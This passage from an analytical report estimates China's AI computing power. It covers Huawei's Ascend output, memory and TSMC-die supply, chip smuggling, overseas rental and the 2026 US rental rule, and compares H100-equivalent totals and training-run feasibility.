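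Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei would then have to rely on CXMT for memory, and its output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to 250,000 or 300,000 in 2026. They thought it could have made more than five million with unlimited memory, and they took this gap as evidence that the controls worked. But the fall didn't happen, and Huawei delivered 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026 alone, according to data from the research company IDC that Baptista and Pan describe in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

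Epoch AI's reconstruction of Huawei's memory supply in 2026 helps explain the error:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues had expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks and subtracts what Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 used, which leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused to make another 150,000. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result speculative. TrendForce relays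 a report that smuggled memory typically costs Chinese buyers several times what others pay.

More important, Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that needs no HBM. It uses a slower type of memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it mainly for the prompt-processing stage of inference. The memory limit was real, but Huawei avoided it for half its chips by accepting a more specialised product.

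The 80,000 Hours figure that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 also comes from the table. That is the share with HBM from CXMT and XMC (240,000 of 1.5 million), so the figure is correct only for HBM. If the slower memory in the 950PR also comes from CXMT, as Epoch AI thinks possible, about two-thirds of Huawei's chips have Chinese memory of some kind. The 16% is a good measure of how dependent China still is on foreign HBM, but not of how many chips Huawei could make if all foreign supplies stopped. With CXMT memory in the 950PR, it could still make close to a million, three-quarters of them the slower type.

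### The dies that TSMC made

Export controls also barred TSMC from making advanced AI processors for Huawei. But TechInsights took a 910C apart and found TSMC dies, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Huawei had obtained the TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese company that was TSMC's official customer. The dies TSMC made for Sophgo matched those of the Ascend 910B.

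Blablová and Rahman put the number of dies at over two million. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, says about three million, and Patel and colleagues say more than 2.9 million. The first figure is a minimum, so the three are compatible. Heim, who led research on computing power at the think tank RAND, blames a lack of basic diligence at TSMC. TSMC says it complied with all regulations. It stopped deliveries to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

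Most estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips at the time were in the tens of thousands, so this one channel was far larger. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that 2.9 million dies are enough to make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Heim estimates that the dies have the combined computing power of about one million H100s. The specifications give a similar figure, since each die has about 38% of an H100's peak speed and 38% of 2.9 million is 1.1 million.

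The chips made from these TSMC dies will keep working for years, so they belong in any count of what China owns. But that supply can't be repeated, and it makes Huawei's past deliveries a poor guide to what SMIC can produce. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly two million dies, and TSMC had supplied more than that. SMIC was also making dies in those years, but Huawei could have delivered all of those Ascends without SMIC's dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last at most another nine months. If they were right, the second half of 2026 is the first period in which Huawei's deliveries depend almost entirely on SMIC.

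### Plans and deliveries in 2026

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, as part of a total of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Particle.news. The Wall Street Journal later reported a total of about 1.5 million, including 750,000 Ascend 950s, according to World Journal. The totals are not directly comparable because Bloomberg's is in dies and The Wall Street Journal's is in chips. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, and the remaining 400,000 dies would make another 200,000 to 400,000 chips, depending on the type. Bloomberg's figure therefore comes to between 800,000 and one million chips.

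The later plan is thus at least 50% larger. The number of dies rises more, from 1.6 million to about three million, but much of that increase comes from the 950's smaller dies. Assuming Epoch AI's mix of chips, the 1.5 million chips contain only about a third more silicon than 1.6 million dies of the old size. To make them, SMIC would need somewhat more wafers or a somewhat better yield, but far less than double of either.

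JP Morgan's estimate was lower than either. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives it as 800,000 to 850,000 dies in 2026, each equivalent to 700 square millimetres. The estimate covers only dies made in Chinese factories, so it leaves out any remaining TSMC dies.

These were all plans or forecasts, and deliveries are better evidence. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000, so their method worked well for that year, when Huawei still had plenty of foreign parts. IDC counted 572,000 for the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than in the first. Its shipments rose by a similar proportion in 2025, from a little over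 300,000 in the first half to about 500,000 in the second. The target is plausible, but more than 300,000 of the planned chips are 950DTs, which Huawei scheduled only for the last quarter and which need the HBM that is hardest to get.

Weak demand is unlikely to be limiting production. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, a top Huawei executive, admitted in October 2026 that the company could not make enough chips even for China. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of Huawei's 950PR had risen by about 20%.

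Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026, they will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents that year. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. By number of chips, Huawei's 1.5 million would be about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, which greatly understates the gap in computing power.

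Other Chinese makers together deliver about as many accelerators as Huawei. IDC counted 1.65 million shipped by all Chinese suppliers in 2025. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000 of them, while Cambricon, an AI chip specialist, and Kunlunxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, shipped around 116,000 each. In the first half of 2026, Huawei had 28% of all accelerator deliveries in China, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon, another chip designer, 3%. Deliveries in those six months totaled two million, so Cambricon's share was about 100,000 chips, nearly as many as it shipped in all of 2025.

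DIGITIMES (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies only 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total for the year. The difference is probably that DIGITIMES counted only high-end chips, while many in IDC's count are small ones for running finished models. Counting each of those as equal to a 910C exaggerates the total. The smaller companies compete with Huawei for scarce memory and, in Cambricon's case, for SMIC's wafers, so more chips from one company can mean fewer from another.

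### Plans to 2030

Huawei has announced successors to the 950 for each year through the end of the decade. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the new schedule brings the training version forward by three quarters, and that Huawei concedes supply can't keep up with demand. The 970 should follow in late 2028.

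On Huawei's roadmap, performance doubles with each of these two generations. Epoch AI points out that SMIC's process will contribute little, because transistor density will rise by only about 20%. Nearly all the gain has to come from bigger dies or more dies per chip. A chip with twice as much silicon uses at least twice as much of a wafer, and more if the dies get bigger and yields fall. Doubling each chip's performance this way would therefore hardly increase the computing power Huawei gets from a wafer. From 2030, Huawei also wants to stack processor dies vertically, which is harder still, because one bad layer ruins the stack. At the 12% yield in Epoch AI's example, only about one in a hundred two-layer stacks of large dies would work.

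More computing power will therefore require many more wafers. The Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to over 500,000 by 2030. The starting figure is disputed. Nikkei Asia put it below 20,000 in February 2026, while another outlet had given SMIC alone 60,000 in December. Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips* (2026) quotes both. The estimates differ partly because some include everything at 7 nanometres and below and others only the newest processes, and because a factory's capacity is larger than its output.

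Starting from 30,000 wafers a month, the plan requires monthly output to rise by an average of 94,000 wafers each year for five years. TrendForce reports that SMIC added about 50,000 in 2025 and expected to add around 40,000 in 2026, but those figures cover all its 300-millimetre wafers, including those for much simpler chips. Huawei is also building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these might together produce more than SMIC. Even so, the 2030 target is several times larger than any production of advanced chips that Chinese companies have demonstrated.

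Memory production would also have to keep pace, and there is a fairly strong case that it could. In 2025, CXMT could already make about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month. Patel and colleagues think it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of that capacity, once it had the equipment to convert its production lines. SemiAnalysis, the research company they work for, expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

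Even with that twentyfold increase, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei would make only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also considers a deliberately generous scenario for 2030, in which China makes more memory than analysts predict and devotes 30% of it to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is up to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Forecasts so far ahead are rough, and a design change upset Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 within months. But Epoch AI's forecast would have to be off by much more than theirs was for Huawei to match Nvidia by 2030.

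Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is more confident. World Journal reports that he told investors Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that the only problem was production capacity, not the hardware or the software around it. He expected capacity to be the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 and the shortage to ease clearly within about five years. DeepSeek uses Ascend chips and has worked closely with Huawei on them, so Liang knows them better than most outside analysts do. But he was speaking to investors, who had an interest in hearing that DeepSeek would have enough chips.

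Liang and Epoch AI agree that China can't make enough chips now, but disagree about what will happen when it can. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and their weaker performance to replace memory as the main constraint from about 2028. If so, the end of the shortage would give Chinese companies many more chips, but each would still do only a fraction of the work of Nvidia's latest.

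## Counting the foreign chips Chinese labs use, and adding up

Chinese manufacturers supply only about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies. The rest comes from foreign chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, which Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle in or rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source up to about the end of 2025 and arrives at a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

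| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A companion article worked backwards from the computing power that China's models need for training and for serving users. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two authors compared their estimates only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide, some of it may be luck. The authors are confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude.

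### Converting unlike chips

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares their peak numbers of 8-bit operations per second, and ChinaTalk does the same. (8-bit numbers are shorter and less precise than the 16-bit numbers common in training, and an H100 handles about twice as many of them per second.) ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1,495,000 of Nvidia's weakened H20s. An H20 performs up to 296 trillion such operations per second and an H100 up to 1,979 trillion, so

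1,495,000 × (296 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents

The result depends heavily on the unit. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it memory about a fifth faster than the H100's. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the count based on arithmetic speed. Because memory speed matters so much for inference, ChinaTalk accepts that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model.

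The H800, an earlier export version of the H100, counts as a full H100 because it does arithmetic about as fast, but Nvidia slowed the links between chips that a large training run depends on. The conversion also ignores software and reliability, which matter most for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. A total in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China could serve with its H20s, and may overstate what its H800s and Ascends can do in a large training run.

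### Legal purchases

Before the first controls in October 2022, Chinese companies bought around 198,000 A100s. Over the following year they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the new limits. After BIS tightened the limits, Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips China bought legally but slightly less than half of the computing power.

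These are the most reliable figures in the count, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The main uncertainty is how many of the early A100s went to China, since Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

The count leaves out the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. After an announcement by President Trump in December 2025, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. Buying 460,000 H200s would double the total computing power that Chinese companies have legally bought so far. The volume limit, half of what Nvidia sells to American customers, would probably allow that many.

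Beijing has been the larger obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, it told companies to hold off in order to protect China's own chip industry. Pride may also have played a part. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. World Journal reports that senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and that regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, reportedly called those who refused to use Chinese chips traitors.

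Chinese companies bought graphics cards instead. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they acquired more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI, with performance just below the export limits. That round number comes from a podcast script and is weaker evidence than a company's accounts. US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the main limit is 4,800, so a card just below the limit is worth at most 0.3 of an H100. A million cards would add up to at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents. They would be less useful than that for training a large model, because they have slower memory than the H20 and lack its fast links to other chips.

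### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts infer the number of smuggled chips from court cases, press reports and trade statistics. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk counts each as roughly one H100, because there is little reason to smuggle weak chips.

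For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew a plausible value for each unknown and added up the results, repeating this 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100-equivalents. News of a single alleged scheme involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips had raised it by 30%, from 240,000.

Epoch AI's own study, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, gives a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is well within that range. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can differ for other reasons.

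Enforcement seems to matter, since Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits, according to 80,000 Hours. Smuggled chips may also be worth less to their owners than legal ones, because Nvidia won't service them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of smuggled chips running.

### Renting abroad

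Rental is the largest channel and the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's estimate starts with known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia. The biggest variable among them is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The American cloud companies declined to say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

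Reports on individual companies leave little doubt that the channel is large. ByteDance rents from DayOne and Bridge, two of the Asia-Pacific region's biggest data centre borrowers, according to *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Alibaba rented in Malaysia from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US accuses of smuggling chips. Data centre companies in the region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often backed by contracts with customers, many of them Chinese.

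ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, citing the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, puts ByteDance's planned data centre capacity in Malaysia at 960 megawatts by 2027. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so that capacity would run nearly 700,000 H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing power from the same electricity. The new US rules may upset these plans, but the plans make ChinaTalk's figure of a million for all Chinese companies together look plausible.

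Companies seem able to use the rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but in training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing matters little. Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia* summarises a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. It said they had moved much more of this work to Singapore and Malaysia after Washington blocked the H20. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the ban.

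Companies can get their training data to chips abroad, though doing so is a nuisance. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives, because an upload could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Distance makes it hard to combine a cluster in Johor with one in Norway for a single training run, so a million rented H100-equivalents amount to many separate clusters.

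### The rental rule of November 2026

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the new rule's threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million for any one Chinese customer. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, usually quoted as 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the same threshold as about 330 chips because it counts newer chips, each with more than twice the H100's TPP.

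The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese company might therefore still rent small amounts of computing power in many unconnected data centres, which would help somewhat with serving customers but little with training a large model. The rule also covers rental through intermediaries and chips already installed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that if a data centre operator won't identify its customers, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

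Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 1 December gave some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission and promised case-by-case decisions. Until those decisions are known, nobody can say how much of the rented million China will lose.

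The evidence so far points to some idle chips in Asian data centres but not to a glut. Ronit Jain, who runs the New York start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to rent it to American buyers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that, on his company's index, the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But the price had started to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule, and was still 58% higher than a year earlier. Jain is also building an exchange for computing capacity, so he gains from attention to the market.

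Reuters reported the first effects on Chinese developers on 26 November, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not yet done so. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, whereas Reuters' source blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. That order of events makes sense, because the rule took effect on 19 November and can't have held up much of the training for a model due that month.

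Moonshot is more exposed, since it rents its computing power and prefers providers abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to 12 or more, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the longer delay assumes a complete cut-off, which case-by-case licensing may not produce.

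The damage will differ by company. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Z.ai, like DeepSeek, has worked with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips.

### From 5% to 14% of the world's compute

ChinaTalk compares its total with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth. Dividing 2.8 by 20 gives 14%, closer to a seventh. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the same date. Adding ChinaTalk's channels one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

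| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese makers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI counts only the chips in the first row. It deliberately leaves out smuggled and rented chips, attributing the rented ones to the cloud companies that own them. Both figures can therefore be right, and the larger one is better for estimating what Chinese developers could use before the rental rule.

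The same distinction explains why Epoch AI calls Huawei the leading source of computing power in China, while 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese computing power at the end of 2027. Epoch AI counts only legal sales to China. With smuggled and rented chips included, the foreign share is already 68% by ChinaTalk's numbers.

ChinaTalk's overall range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is probably too wide. Its low end is the sum of the four estimates' low ends, and its high end is the sum of their high ends, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining the estimates gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

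A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, about the peak of one H100 at 16 bits. If the official figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for chips inside China. It equals only about 800,000 if it counts 8-bit operations.

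China's stock of AI compute grew in 2026, but its share of the world total probably did not. Epoch AI expects Huawei to supply 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, almost as many as all Chinese makers had supplied before then. It expects 23 million from Nvidia, more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

### What the headline ratios divide

Commentators quote several ratios between American and Chinese computing power as if they were rival answers to one question. They have different numerators and denominators:

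| Figure | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| "About 50 times" (80,000 Hours) | AI computing power that each country makes | 50 to 1 |
| "Roughly 16x" (Institute for Progress) | Computing power available to leading US and Chinese labs, rentals included | 16 to 1 |
| 14% (Bernstein) | China's AI computing power in 2025 as a share of the US level | 7 to 1 |
| 74% and 14% (Federal Reserve) | Each country's share of the world's high-end AI capacity | 5 to 1 |

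The first figure covers only production, so it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies use. "Makes" is also imprecise, because TSMC manufactures most American-designed chips in Taiwan. 80,000 Hours doesn't say which year or which chips the ratio covers, and it is hard to reproduce from other estimates. Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026 imply a ratio of 26 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei. Including Google's and other American chips would raise that ratio, while including the smaller Chinese makers would lower it. Getting to 50 to 1 probably requires a narrower count of Chinese chips, such as one that excludes those with foreign memory.

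The second figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. ChinaTalk reports it as a ratio between the top US labs and Chinese labs, but 80,000 Hours treats it as a ratio between countries, saying that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. That would be much too high by ChinaTalk's count, in which the rest of the world together had only about six times as much as China, or ten times without the rentals.

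Bernstein's 14%, which World Journal takes from The Wall Street Journal, is relative to the US level, while ChinaTalk's 14% is a share of the world total, but the two are compatible. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. The 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China are 13% of those companies' total.

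The Federal Reserve gives Chinese and American shares of the world total, and their ratio puts China at 19% of the American level, somewhat above Bernstein's estimate. If the shares are based on where computers are located, as such figures usually are, a cluster that ByteDance rents in Johor counts toward Malaysia's share.

The ratio between labs is the most relevant to the argument about replicating frontier models, because labs train the models. The production ratio will matter more in later years, when today's chips have worn out or become obsolete.

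### What one lab can use

The 2.8 million H100-equivalents are split among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and many others, including universities, state bodies and ordinary businesses.

American labs don't have the whole American stock either. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were in operation worldwide. It also guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's five million. That would give the four leading American labs about six million. If the ratio of 16 to 1 compares totals and applies to roughly the same date, the Chinese labs together had under 400,000, about a seventh of ChinaTalk's national figure. This rough calculation combines separate estimates, but it shows that developers can have much less compute available than the national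 total.

The chips are also physically scattered. Chinese local governments encouraged a boom in data centre construction in 2023 and 2024, with more than 500 projects announced and at least 150 completed by the end of 2024. According to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which summarises MIT Technology Review, Chinese publications reported that up to 80% of the new capacity stood idle in early 2025. Many of the data centres were in western and central provinces with cheap electricity but slow connections to users. By late 2026 Huawei could not meet demand, a shortage that could exist even while some chips sat in poorly located data centres.

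Companies also need chips to serve their customers. ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users. Suppose a large company has 15% of the national total, or 420,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them serve customers and a third of the rest go into the final training run, that run gets 70,000. These shares are invented, but the result is well above the 20,000 H100s that would train the hypothetical model in the first section in about five weeks. The largest Chinese companies can therefore attempt big runs despite fragmentation, though it limits how many they can attempt and how many experiments they can run beforehand.

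Start-ups have far less compute. Reuters relays a report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At Liquid Compute's November price for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, or some 6,000 H100-equivalents. Long contracts are usually cheaper, so the real number may have been higher. Losing the deal could matter to Moonshot, but it would barely change the national total.

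### Could the state pool the chips?

A government that can tell companies which chips to buy might also tell them to hand over their chips to one national project. Pooling would remove much of the disadvantage of having the chips split among companies. The 1.82 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025 exceeded the average for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which together had fewer than four million. That was still much less than Google's five million, but a single laboratory with all of those chips could have competed in computing power with most of its American rivals.

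In practice, the pool would provide less usable compute than its total, because it would mix H20s, Ascends, older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones, spread over hundreds of sites with different software and slow links between them. Taking all of them would also shut down chatbots and other services that hundreds of millions of people use. Beijing could more easily give a single developer a tenth to a fifth of the stock, or 180,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. That might be several times what a start-up has now, but well below the average for the three American labs.

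The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, examined a scenario deliberately favourable to China. In it, the US continues to enforce its chip controls poorly and barely centralises its computing power, while China centralises almost all of its own between 2026 and 2027. The US still came out ahead. This result depends on the group's estimates of how much computing power each country has, but assuming that the US would barely centralise favours China, because Washington could respond to a Chinese national project with one of its own.

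If China were going to pool nearly all its chips by 2027, the effort would have to be well under way by now. But in November 2026, Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe, which it would hardly need to do if Beijing had started dividing the national stock among its leading labs.

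## Whether older chips can train a frontier model

China's stock of accelerators supports the argument only if those chips can train a frontier model. Most of the ones inside China are older Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascends, and each does less work than the chips American companies now install. A company can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The number it needs is

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds)

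As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilization. The table works this out from chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected. (One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.)

| Chip | Released | 16-bit peak | Power per chip | Chips needed | Power for all chips |
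|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 1,000 W | 82,000 | 82 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 TFLOP/s | 700 W | 186,000 | 130 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 TFLOP/s | 700 W | 244,000 | 171 MW |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 TFLOP/s | 400 W | 589,000 | 236 MW |

On arithmetic alone, even the A100, a chip from 2020, is good enough. Chinese companies legally bought 198,000 A100s and 121,000 similar A800s, which together would finish the run in about five and a half months. For Huawei's 910C, 244,000 chips are a little over a third of the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025, and more than half of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expected for 2026.

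The number of chips needed depends heavily on utilization. At 20% utilization, the same run needs 428,000 910Cs, nearly all of 2026's production. The number also grows in proportion to the size of the run, and there is no good estimate of that size for the closed models of 2026. If one of them took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a run of the same size would need almost a million 910Cs. A follower short of chips could halve the number it needs by training for 180 days instead of 90, but this would add three months to its lag.

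*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training on H800s. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%. Real runs can fall well short of that, even on the newest American chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300s, or 18% including slow periods after restarts. At 21%, the number of B200s in the table would rise from 82,000 to 136,000. Nvidia clusters can therefore have low utilization too, and comparing a well-tuned Nvidia cluster with a badly tuned Ascend one exaggerates the difference between the chips.

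### Links, breakdowns and electricity

The formula treats 244,000 chips as one very fast chip. In practice, the chips work on different pieces of text at the same time, and after every step they must combine their adjustments to the parameters before any of them can start the next. A large model also has to be split across chips, so one group calculates the first layers and passes the results to the next group, which may sit idle until they arrive.

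*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that exchanging data takes 10 to 15% of the time with only 64 chips, and that waiting takes another 15 to 25% when a model is split into four successive stages. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning work to machines without regard to which ones are close together can slow training by a factor of two or three. A company that uses more chips has to reduce more of these losses through engineering, so one that replaces 82,000 fast chips with 244,000 slower ones may need more chips than the formula suggests.

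Larger clusters also break down more often. If one chip fails, the run usually stops and resumes from the last saved copy of the model. Suppose, as a made-up rate, that each chip causes a stop once in 50,000 hours, or about six years. A cluster of 2,000 chips would then stop about once a day, one of 82,000 every 37 minutes and one of 244,000 every 12 minutes. Operators of large clusters keep spare machines and try to restart only the affected part, but tripling the number of chips still triples the stops at any given failure rate. Blablová and Rahman say that China's domestic chips tend to have many defects, which would make stops more frequent.

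Electricity is the easiest of these problems for China. The 910Cs in the table draw about twice as much power as the B200s, roughly 340 megawatts compared with 160, including cooling and other equipment. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power lets a Chinese company tolerate inefficient chips, but it doesn't help a company that can't get enough of them.

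### Number formats and software

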